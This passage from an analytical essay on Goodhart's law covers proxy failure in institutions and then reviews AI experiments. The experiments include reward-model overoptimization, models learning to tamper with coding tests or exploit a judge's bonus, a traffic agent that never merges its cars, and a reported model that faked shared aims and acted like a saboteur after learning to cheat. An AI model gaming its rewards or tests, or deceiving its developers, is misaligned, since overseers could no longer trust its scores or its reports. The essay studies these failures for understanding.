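(variance of true quality among outputs with score s) / (variance of the error).

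This can't be negative, so a higher score never means lower expected quality, and V(n) never falls. The result holds however true quality is distributed, as long as it has limits. It extends to every error whose probability density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Gui and colleagues also prove that this is the exact boundary for independent errors. For any other error curve, one can find a mix of good and bad outputs where a higher score sometimes means lower quality. (Heavy-tailed errors are on the wrong side of the boundary.)

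The proxy gap can also widen while the goal stays flat. Wahi reports that after an automatic revision to a prompt, an AI judge approved 80.0% of a system's stated reasons, up from 23.1%. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

A flat stretch doesn't prove that optimization has gone too far, either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training in which a model gradually shifts towards higher-scoring outputs. If a common bad output scores above the model's current average but below the best output, the model can linger near it and improve only slowly. An engineer who ended training when progress towards the goal levelled off would have stopped too early.

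A long record of improvement is weak evidence about what comes next. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until n, the number of outputs compared, approaches 1/δ. If the top 0.01% of outputs are worthless, they can lower the expected quality in a test with 100 outputs by at most 1% of the quality range. In one of their simulations, the errors had a tail just heavy enough to guarantee that true quality would eventually fall back to the average, yet quality was still rising at 512 outputs.

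### Reaching the edge

Extremal Goodhart may seem the likeliest mechanism to cause sudden failure, but one of its two standard models produces a very slow decline.

In Garrabrant's bounded bell curve, proxy and goal are correlated but no point can lie outside a circle. In an example with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 3, both quantities average 0 and would have a standard deviation of 1 without the boundary. Among 10 draws, the one with the highest proxy value has an average goal value of about 1.1. This average rises to 1.4 with 100 draws, then falls to 1.3 with 1,000, 0.8 with 100,000 and 0.3 with ten million. Meanwhile, the selected draw's proxy value rises from about 2.1 with 100 draws towards its limit of 3. Only one point in the circle reaches that limit, and its goal value is 0.

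Whether the failure looks smooth depends partly on what is on the horizontal axis. The decline is gradual when plotted against the number of draws, since each tenfold increase in search lowers goal value by only a few tenths of a point. It is steep when plotted against the proxy, because goal value falls by about 0.6 over the last tenth of a point before the limit.

The same thing can happen without any bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarizes a geometric account by Skalse and colleagues, in which the possible behaviours of an AI system form a many-sided solid. The best behaviour for the proxy and the best behaviour for the goal diverge once optimization reaches a face of the solid where proxy and goal conflict. Institutions have boundaries too, such as a fixed budget or the length of a nurse's shift. Once a hospital has no spare money or staff time, it can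 raise its satisfaction score only by making something else worse.

The other standard model is Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime. Suppose the goal equals the proxy M up to a threshold a = 10, and M − 8 beyond it. The goal then drops from 10 to 2 at the threshold and does not return to 10 until the proxy reaches 18. Observations from below the threshold are enough to work out the first rule exactly, but not the second. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and the usual relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

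Even here, the break is sudden only for a single system that moves past 10. If a regulator accepts every system above some minimum score and slowly raises the minimum, systems below 10 drop out of the accepted group a few at a time, and the group's average goal value falls gradually.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other kind of extremal failure, in which the regulator's model is too crude, can be milder. Suppose the goal is M − M³/300. Up to M = 2, a straight line fits to within about 1.5%. But the goal peaks at M = 10, where it is a third lower than the line predicts, and falls back to zero by about M = 17. Someone who keeps measuring the goal gets some warning of this decline, because the goal's growth slows well before the peak.

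### A firm that switches to gaming

A sudden break can come from a choice between two ways of raising the proxy, even without a boundary or a new regime in the world. The following example uses invented numbers.

A firm has capability c, which grows as it adopts better AI. If it works honestly, the proxy and the goal both equal √c, so extra capability brings diminishing returns. If it games the measure, the proxy equals c − 6 and the goal is 0. Gaming uses up a fixed 6 units of capability, perhaps for finding a loophole and hiding its use. The firm chooses whichever option gives the higher proxy.

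At capability c = 4, honest work scores 2 and gaming would score −2, so the firm is honest. At c = 9 both score 3, and beyond that gaming scores more, so the firm switches and the goal drops from 3 to 0. The proxy does not jump at the switch. The only visible change is that it grows faster, by a full point per unit of capability instead of about a sixth, which looks like success.

Neither the firm's aims nor the proxy changed at c = 9. The honest firm at c = 8 already cared only about the proxy, and honest work happened to be the best way to raise it. Years of good results from such a firm are evidence that gaming was not yet a better way to raise the proxy, not that the firm values the goal.

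Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a similar argument about AI agents. They conjecture that an agent puts all its resources into production until it reaches a critical capability, above which it diverts some to making its work harder to evaluate. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off. They have not fully proved either conjecture. Their threshold is the point where the marginal benefit of manipulation first matches its marginal cost, so manipulation could start at zero and grow gradually. In the firm's case, the fixed cost and the all-or-nothing choice turn a gradual shift into a break. If the firm could game the measure a little at a time at low cost, the goal would decline gradually too.

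In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which an agent that fully maximizes a proxy for outcomes does worse than one acting without any knowledge of its environment, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. One condition is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, but they argue that the problem would remain even if the value of some outcomes could be inferred from others. They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy will improve on the starting point if the agent pursues it with limited pressure, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". Outcomes can therefore improve before they collapse as the pressure increases, but the theorems don't determine how steep the fall is.

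### From one firm to many

Suppose the fixed cost of gaming varies evenly from 2 to 12 across many firms. A firm with cost k switches when c − √c reaches k, so the first firms switch at c = 4 and the last at c = 16. If the firms instead all use the same AI system, they might face the same cost of 6. The table compares the two cases.

| Capability | Average goal, varied costs | Average proxy, varied costs | Average goal, same AI system | Average proxy, same AI system |
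|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.0, then 0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

With varied costs, the average goal peaks at about 2.1 and then declines smoothly to 0. Each firm in that average, however, loses between 2 and 4 points in a single break. Whether the decline is gradual or sudden therefore depends partly on whether one examines a single firm or national figures.

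When firms share an AI system, they all start gaming the measure at the same point, so the break occurs across the whole industry at once. The public does better for a while, because no firm games the measure before c = 9, but it loses an early warning. When costs vary between firms, the first firms start gaming while most are still honest, and regulators can learn from those cases before the problem becomes widespread.

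The illustration exaggerates how closely firms would move together. Firms that buy the same AI system still differ in their staff, their incentives and how often anyone audits them, so they would switch at different times. I don't know of a direct measurement of how far a shared system synchronizes firms.

There is, however, a suggestive parallel inside a single AI model. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines a model that trains on many problems at once and is rewarded according to its own assessment of its answers. Above a critical number of problems, every problem converges on the same answer, so the self-assessed reward reaches its maximum while accuracy falls to chance. Below that number, the same training only makes the model more consistent on each problem. The critical number depends heavily on how strongly training on one problem affects the others, and doubling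 that influence cuts it by more than three quarters. A model that starts out confident enough never collapses. Problems inside one model are coupled much more tightly than firms in a market, so this is at most an analogy, but it does show that stronger coupling can bring a collective break closer. (The experiments on harder training include other measured threshold breaks.)

In both versions of the illustration, the average proxy rises throughout. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that reward hacking in AI training can't be detected from the proxy alone, because the proxy keeps improving. Its partial remedy is to score several qualities separately and watch for an imbalance between them. In the illustration, a regulator would have to measure the goal itself in individual firms, since a modest dip in the average could hide a total failure in some of them. It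 would also have to measure regularly, because a gap between the proxy and the goal that has widened slowly for years can become public in a single week, as happened with the car industry's emissions tests.

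## Theory of acting on an indicator and being judged by one

In causal and adversarial Goodhart, someone changes the things being measured, whereas a firm that picks the best of a thousand advertisements leaves them all as they were. When a school coaches its pupils for an exam, or a borrower tidies up an account before applying for a loan, the old data that made the measure look reliable no longer describe the people being measured.

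### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams of causal Goodhart, which differ in where the regulator intervenes. An arrow means "causes", and X is a third variable.

| Where the regulator acts | Diagram | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| On a shared cause, X | G ← X → M | Both may rise, but differences in M now reveal less about G |
| On a link between goal and measure, X | G → X → M | M can rise while G stays the same |
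| On the measure itself | Any | M takes whatever value the regulator gives it |

As an example of a shared cause, suppose that the score in each of two exams depends on test-taking skill and on knowledge of its subject. If skill and knowledge of each subject vary equally and independently, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A teacher who trains every pupil to the same high level of test-taking skill raises both scores but cuts their correlation to zero, so a school can no longer use the first score to predict the second.

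In the other two cases, raising the indicator need not help the goal. If learning makes pupils confident, and confident pupils interview well, a coach who teaches confidence directly can raise the interview marks of pupils who have learnt nothing. Someone who warms a thermometer with a lamp changes the reading without warming the room.

A measure can lose its link with the goal without the goal getting worse. The harm comes later, if the regulator keeps trusting the measure or if raising it used up resources needed for the goal.

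### When other people know the measure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart according to whether the regulator pays the other agent. They name the unpaid version after Campbell's law, and the players' representative in the basketball example is a case of it. In their model, the agent ranks options by its own goal multiplied by X, the part of the regulator's measure that isn't G. If X averages zero, that ranking is useless to the agent across the whole population, but it does track the agent's goal among options with a high X, which the regulator's rule favors. So even if the agent only weakly filters the options before the regulator chooses, it can steer the choice toward its own goal.

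In the paid version, the cobra effect, the agent looks for another cause of M that the regulator had treated as fixed. Before the bounty, nobody had a reason to farm cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects. For example, a school paid for exam results could turn away weak applicants without changing what any pupil knows.

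*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case from Hanoi. In 1902 French colonial officials offered a reward for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw live, tailless rats in the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

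### Real work and cheaper gaming

A small model shows how AI might change the balance between real work and gaming. A contractor earns 1 for each point of a measure M = g + y, where g is real improvement and y is gaming. Improvement costs the contractor g²/(2a) and gaming costs y²/(2b), so a higher a or b makes the corresponding activity easier. Further improvement costs g/a per point, and the contractor continues until this equals the payment of 1, which gives g = a. By the same reasoning, y = b.

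With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the measure rises by 1.1 and 91% of the gain is real. If AI makes gaming ten times easier, b becomes 1, the measure rises by 2, and 50% of the gain is real. If AI also makes real work ten times easier, a becomes 10, the measure rises by 11, and the real share returns to 91%.

The share therefore depends on which activity AI helps more. A tool that drafts hospital records, for example, could free doctors to treat patients or help the hospital bill for more. The amount of gaming, by contrast, rises from 0.1 to 1 when gaming gets easier and stays at 1 when real work gets easier too. Someone who uses the measure to judge progress may care mostly about the share, but an insurer paying for false claims cares about the amount.

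In this model, paying less per point reduces real work and gaming in the same proportion, so it reduces waste without making the contractor more honest. If each point of real improvement is worth 1 to the payer, the rate that leaves the most value after subtracting the costs of real work and gaming is a/(a + b), which equals the real share. This rate falls from 0.91 to 0.5 when gaming becomes ten times cheaper. If the payer then kept the rate at 1, the improvement would be worth 1, but the contractor would spend 0.5 on producing it and another 0.5 on gaming, leaving the two together no better off than if they had done nothing.

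### When both use the same effort

So far cheaper gaming has widened the proxy gap without reducing real improvement. This changes if the two compete for the same hours. Let e be the effort on real work and f the effort on gaming, so that g = √a·e and y = √b·f. The earlier costs then become e²/2 + f²/2. Now add a term ρef, which makes each activity more tiring the more the contractor does of the other. At ρ = 0 the efforts are separate, as before, and at ρ = 1 only total effort matters. With a = 1 and a payment of 1 per point, real improvement is:

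| Ease of gaming, b | Separate efforts (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Fully shared (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With partly shared effort, real improvement falls gradually to 0 while the measure rises from 1 to 4. With fully shared effort, the contractor spends every hour on whichever activity raises the measure more, so real improvement drops from 1 to 0 as soon as b passes 1. This sudden drop requires only a limited number of hours and two ways to spend them, whereas the earlier example of the firm that switched to gaming also required a fixed cost.

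Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who divides effort among tasks. In one of their models, a builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as care and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless if the builder gives those qualities no attention. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention away from quality, so among contracts that pay in proportion to the measure, the best one has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

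In this model, people don't cheat but shift their effort from parts of the goal that aren't measured to parts that are. A teacher who drills basic skills to earn a bonus does teach them, and the test scores are accurate, but the pupils get less practice in reasoning.

The proof relies on strong assumptions, especially that people will do decent work without a bonus. It also depends on the tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger. As an alternative to weaker incentives, they suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that a strong bonus in the first job can't draw effort away from the second.

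### Predicting the response

A regulator may be able to allow for people's responses to a measure if those responses are predictable. The difficulty, which the economist Robert Lucas raised in 1976, is that people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Under this argument, known as the Lucas critique, some relationships may still hold after a policy change, but past data alone can't show which ones. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's summary that a change of policy makes earlier observations useless unless the researcher has an explicit model of what people want, know and can do, and can use it to recompute how they will respond.

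Hennessy and Goodhart (the same Goodhart) apply this prescription to machine learning. A statistician trains a prediction model on clean data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data to get higher predictions. If the model gives an attribute a weight of β, and changing the attribute by an amount m costs cm²/2, everyone changes it by β/c, by the same calculation as for the contractor's gaming. The change inflates each prediction by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the error. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone shifts the attribute by half a unit and raises their prediction by 1 point. Methods such as ridge regression, which statisticians use to keep weights small and avoid overfitting, therefore also limit the error from gaming.

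The statistician can remove this error by subtracting β²/c from every prediction. If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, the statistician has to reduce the weights. Either way, the predictions become as accurate as they would be without manipulation. But people keep manipulating, because anyone who stopped would get a prediction that was too low. In the numerical example, each person bears a cost of 0.5 and gains nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that, in ridge regression, a statistician who cares only about accuracy shrinks the weights less than one who also counts these costs.

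The correction is simple because everyone faces the same known cost. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, drop this assumption. Each borrower can inflate a financial figure by a fixed amount, at a cost the lender can't see. Borrowers with weak finances have more to gain, because a better score lowers their interest rate by more. Gamba and Hennessy show that the intercept, the slope or both are lower in the manipulated data than in the clean data, unless the figure never predicted repayment.

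More manipulation can make the lender's problem easier. If the figure is a strong enough predictor, there can be an equilibrium in which every borrower inflates it. The ranking of borrowers is then the same as in the clean data, and the lender only has to lower the intercept. Gamba and Hennessy find that a lender sometimes does best to give the figure too much weight, to push everyone into manipulating it. Uneven gaming therefore does the most damage to a ranking. If cheap AI tools let everyone game a measure equally, the ranking might recover, but the waste would remain and anyone who took the raw numbers at face value would still be misled.

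### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies yes-or-no decisions. It starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy books they didn't read. In the paper's model, the school publishes a rule, and each family then changes its data if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The school wants its decisions to be right about the families as they were before the change.

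Suppose the school wants families who already own more than 50 books, and acceptance is worth the price of 20 books to everyone. The school should require 70. Families who started with more than 50 will buy enough to reach 70, and the others won't find it worthwhile. Every decision is correct, but many of the accepted families have had to buy books they didn't want.

Hardt and colleagues prove that something similar works whenever the cost of a change is the difference between a score for the end point and a score for the starting point. An efficient algorithm can then learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. For costs in general, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when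 there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong, but the gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

Unequal costs also lead to errors here. If acceptance is worth only 10 books to poorer families, a poorer family that owns 55 won't buy the 15 more it needs, and the school will wrongly reject it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when an institution makes its classifier more robust to gaming, it also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

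All these models leave out real improvement and attempts to change the rule, both of which institutions deal with constantly. They treat every change in the data as gaming, although some of the children might read the new books. They also assume that people accept the published rule and respond to it, while companies often try to change it.

### Proxy failure and what limits it

John and colleagues argue that cases like these are examples of one phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. They claim that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, even if nobody intends it. Their examples include markets, brains and peahens. A long tail may once have been a good sign of a healthy peacock, but peahens' preference for long tails then favored longer and longer ones.

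In their account, a proxy diverges only if nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains the pressure. Peacocks' tails stopped growing when the disadvantages outweighed the extra mating success. Oliver Braganza, one of the paper's four authors, gives a business example in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). A firm whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would go out of business, so its managers have a reason to watch for proxy failure. But Braganza adds that profit is itself a proxy for welfare. Competition can therefore correct a firm's bad internal measures without preventing profitable harm.

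Regulators can also add a second measure for whatever the first one neglects, then a third. Braganza considers this almost always useful, but it leads to a "proxy treadmill", in which measurement systems become ever more complex and take up time and staff, leaving less time in a hospital, for example, to treat patients.

I find the general account convincing as a description, but it predicts little until someone measures both the pressure and the constraints. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, makes the more basic objection that whether a proxy has failed depends on how broadly one views the system. A rise in a hospital's billing might be a failure from the patients' point of view and a success from the owners'. This matters less when people have agreed on the goal beforehand, as they had in Hanoi. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, thinks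 that John and colleagues understate the problem, because academics, journals and other players reinforce one another's proxy failures, outsiders exploit the proxies, and some proxies replace the goal.

### Competing on a proxy

An earlier paper, Braganza (2018), *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated what competition does to a proxy. The competitors could be laboratories trying to publish or companies trying to make a profit. Each has a way of working that favors the proxy or the goal to some degree, and each chooses how much effort to make. Competitors with low proxy scores risk elimination. Those eliminated are replaced by newcomers who copy the winners' ways of working with small variations.

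The angle between the proxy and the goal represents how good the proxy is. At 0° they are the same. At 60°, effort aimed purely at the proxy does half as much for the goal as for the proxy. At 90° it does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it harms the goal. The same pressure to compete can therefore be useful or destructive, depending on the proxy.

In the model, competition can make people work harder, although effort is highest when competition is moderate. Competition also removes those who care more about the goal than the proxy, which can happen even if nobody decides to game the proxy. A careful laboratory that publishes less may close, and newcomers learn their methods from the laboratories that survive. Over time, this selection changes the practices available to select from.

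Braganza's simulated systems settle at a fairly stable level of partial corruption, despite the word "inevitable" in the paper's title. That level depends on how much information the proxy carries about the goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well for its own sake. More intense competition mainly affects how the system reaches that level. If this is right, the proxy gap in an established profession should widen for a while and then level off, unless something changes the proxy or the people. Handing the work to AI systems could change both, since it would add new ways to raise the proxy and replace workers who care about the goal with software that may have been trained only on the score.

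## Experiments that train AI harder on an imperfect score

In a laboratory, researchers can train an AI model only on a score while also tracking the goal the score is meant to represent, which few schools or hospitals can do. Some use a larger, better scorer to stand in for the goal, while others write the goal into a simulation. True quality, as measured by a stand-in scorer, has mostly declined smoothly. It has often dropped suddenly in simulations where a model can raise its score in a few very different ways.

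### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They tested how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimized harder against a reward model. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score is the proxy, and the gold score is the goal.

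They applied pressure through best-of-n sampling and through reinforcement learning. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They measured how far optimization had gone by the distance d from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n:

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Choosing from 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, from 1,000 about 2.4, and from 60,000 about 3.2. If the starting model's average gold score is 0, the gold score R at distance d closely follows

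R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The gold score falls very slowly as n increases, because d grows so slowly with n. If the score peaked at 150 answers, it would return to 0 at about 26 million answers.

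Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. The researchers also failed to find a good formula for the proxy score, so their work predicts the goal better than it predicts the proxy gap.

Larger reward models made the curve peak later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit reward models of every size, and only β fell as they grew. A small drop in β can move the peak a lot. If α were 1, for example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same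 distance.

These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can behave very differently. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. As the number of answers grew, the top answer's proxy score never fell, but its gold score went up, down and up again.

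The gold model also preferred the pothole to the sponge, and most people probably wouldn't. Gao and colleagues say the experiment's main limitation is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### What later curves confirm and correct

Similar curves appear in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method when GPT-4's judgments are treated as the goal. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

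Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theorem says, roughly, that the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

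√2 · σ · min(d, √log C),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and C is the number of comparisons. This accounts for the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, which is roughly proportional to d. It also implies that more optimization stops being useful once d² is about as large as log C.

In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly in line with √log C, which is extremely slow growth. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log C, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion. Better data therefore postpones overoptimization, but each further improvement requires many more comparisons.

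This square-root formula fits significantly better than a plain logarithm for the larger proxies, but the two fit about equally well for the smallest. The theorem limits the height of the peak but doesn't predict the fall beyond it. In the proof, the proxy that comes close to the limit is the best estimate of true quality given the data, and optimizing such an estimate does no harm on average. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model, and they didn't use human preferences.

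Many developers now use a language model as the judge, which reads two answers and writes which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. Their gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on short stories, and they trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges generated written reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

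On a fixed set of stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than those that gave only verdicts, at every size. But they were usually worse to train against. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model's peak rating from the gold judge was higher when it trained against a verdict-only judge. Training a judge for longer could also make it worse to train against. A version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Choosing a proxy by its past agreement with the goal can therefore be a mistake, much as it was for the central banks that targeted the monetary aggregate with the best record.

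Raychev and colleagues also found that larger writing models could go wrong sooner. When trained against a judge that reasoned, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps, while a 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. This result isn't directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' finding about language model size, which it seems to contradict, because they measured distance from the starting model instead of training steps. Raychev and colleagues' surviving records of distance are too heavily processed to show whether the two findings conflict or to test the older formulas.

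The gold judge also misses some flaws. In one setting, 94% of the stories a writing model produced at its peak opened with the same line. When a different AI judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### Nine faulty proxies

None of these average curves drops suddenly, but *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports several sudden drops. The researchers used four simulated tasks: driving in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, flying a plane in the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task, they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version, making nine faulty versions in all. They then trained models of different sizes on the faulty versions. The largest models had 100 to 10,000 times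 as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Does true reward fall in larger models? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
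| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a busy highway from an on-ramp. The AI drives some of the cars, and simulated humans drive the rest. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small models merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged them. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway kept their speed. But the average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

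In the pandemic task, the AI could raise, lower or maintain restrictions in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. The proxy included health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care, which kept infections and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call the policy a success.

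The insulin task shows that a simulation can also produce a gradual decline. Larger models gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more than it saved in emergency visits. A dose can increase in small steps, unlike a car's choice of whether to merge.

Whether a row looks reassuring depends on what Pan and colleagues varied. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, using larger models did no harm, but training for longer did, after a period in which the proxy and true rewards rose together. The four threshold breaks also come from a limited number of models spread over a wide range of sizes, so what looks like a sudden drop could be a steep but continuous decline.

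Checking the correlation between proxy and goal would have given little warning, because it was positive in most of the cases the researchers examined, even in models that had learned to exploit the proxy. They also tried to detect bad models by comparing their behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one, but every detector they report performed close to chance or worse on at least one task. The proxy itself rose quickly at the breaks, which might serve as a warning sign. But in the earlier example of a firm that switches to gaming, the proxy did not jump, so a regulator shouldn't count on this sign either.

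### When cheating takes over

Pan and colleagues mostly compared finished models. Other researchers have followed single models through training to see when they start to cheat.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in an AI judge. The judge gave each answer an ordinary score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The ordinary score served as the goal and the total as the proxy. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total then kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

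Cheating began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting. It began earlier when the useless feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training on good answers reinforced the feature too. In five of the six settings, the model's use of the feature then surged within 100 steps. The exception was a rigid text format that the model had difficulty producing even on request. A model that learned to praise itself also got worse at following instructions. It scored 23.7 on a separate test of this skill, against 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with the unflawed judge.

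A model that behaves honestly midway through training may still learn to cheat later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on coding problems where the models could tamper with the tests. For about 10 steps the models tried to cheat and failed. They then mostly solved the problems honestly, so someone who checked them at step 20 would have thought they had stopped cheating. At about step 25 they found a form of cheating that worked, and it soon dominated. The same pattern appeared in all five repeats for each model.

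The largest set of such runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which reports 325 training runs on coding problems. In most of them, the instructions named a test function without showing it, so a model could write an easy test and pass. Deng and colleagues recorded the training step at which at least half of the answers cheated. This step varied widely with the details of training, and also between repeats with identical settings. It came earlier when models sampled more answers per problem or started with easy problems. Some models that cheated more before training took longer to reach it.

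Steady learning can produce a surge in cheating. Suppose a model cheats in one answer in 10,000, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 10% because cheating scores higher than honest work. Cheating stays below 1% of answers for the first 48 steps but reaches half by about step 97, and it rises from 10% to 90% in only 46 steps. If the odds instead grow by 20% per step, cheating reaches half by about step 51. Starting with ten times as much cheating at the original growth rate moves the halfway point only to about step 72. This may be why the initial rate was such a poor guide in Deng and colleagues' runs.

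Learning to cheat can change a model's other behaviour at the same time. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat in some of the company's own coding environments. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, the model also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious goals and acted in ways that resembled sabotage. Anthropic reported that these behaviours increased sharply when the model learned to cheat. The researchers had given the model information about possible cheats beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show when a model would discover them unaided. But it suggests that when a model abruptly starts to cheat on one measure, outcomes that the measure never covered can abruptly get worse too.

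### Why some curves bend and others break

Gao and colleagues' language model could raise its proxy score gradually, with slightly longer or more confident answers, and they averaged the results over many questions. In the traffic task, merging and stopping are separate strategies with little in between. Once a model is capable enough to find the strategy with the higher score, using the other one would only lower its score.

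Whether a score fails gradually or suddenly seems to depend on whether the model can exploit it a little at a time, rather than on whether the score is learned or hand-written. Wang, Hao and colleagues used a learned judge and still saw surges, because their bonus was all or nothing and a single trick earned the whole of it. The insulin task used a hand-written proxy, and the decline was gradual.

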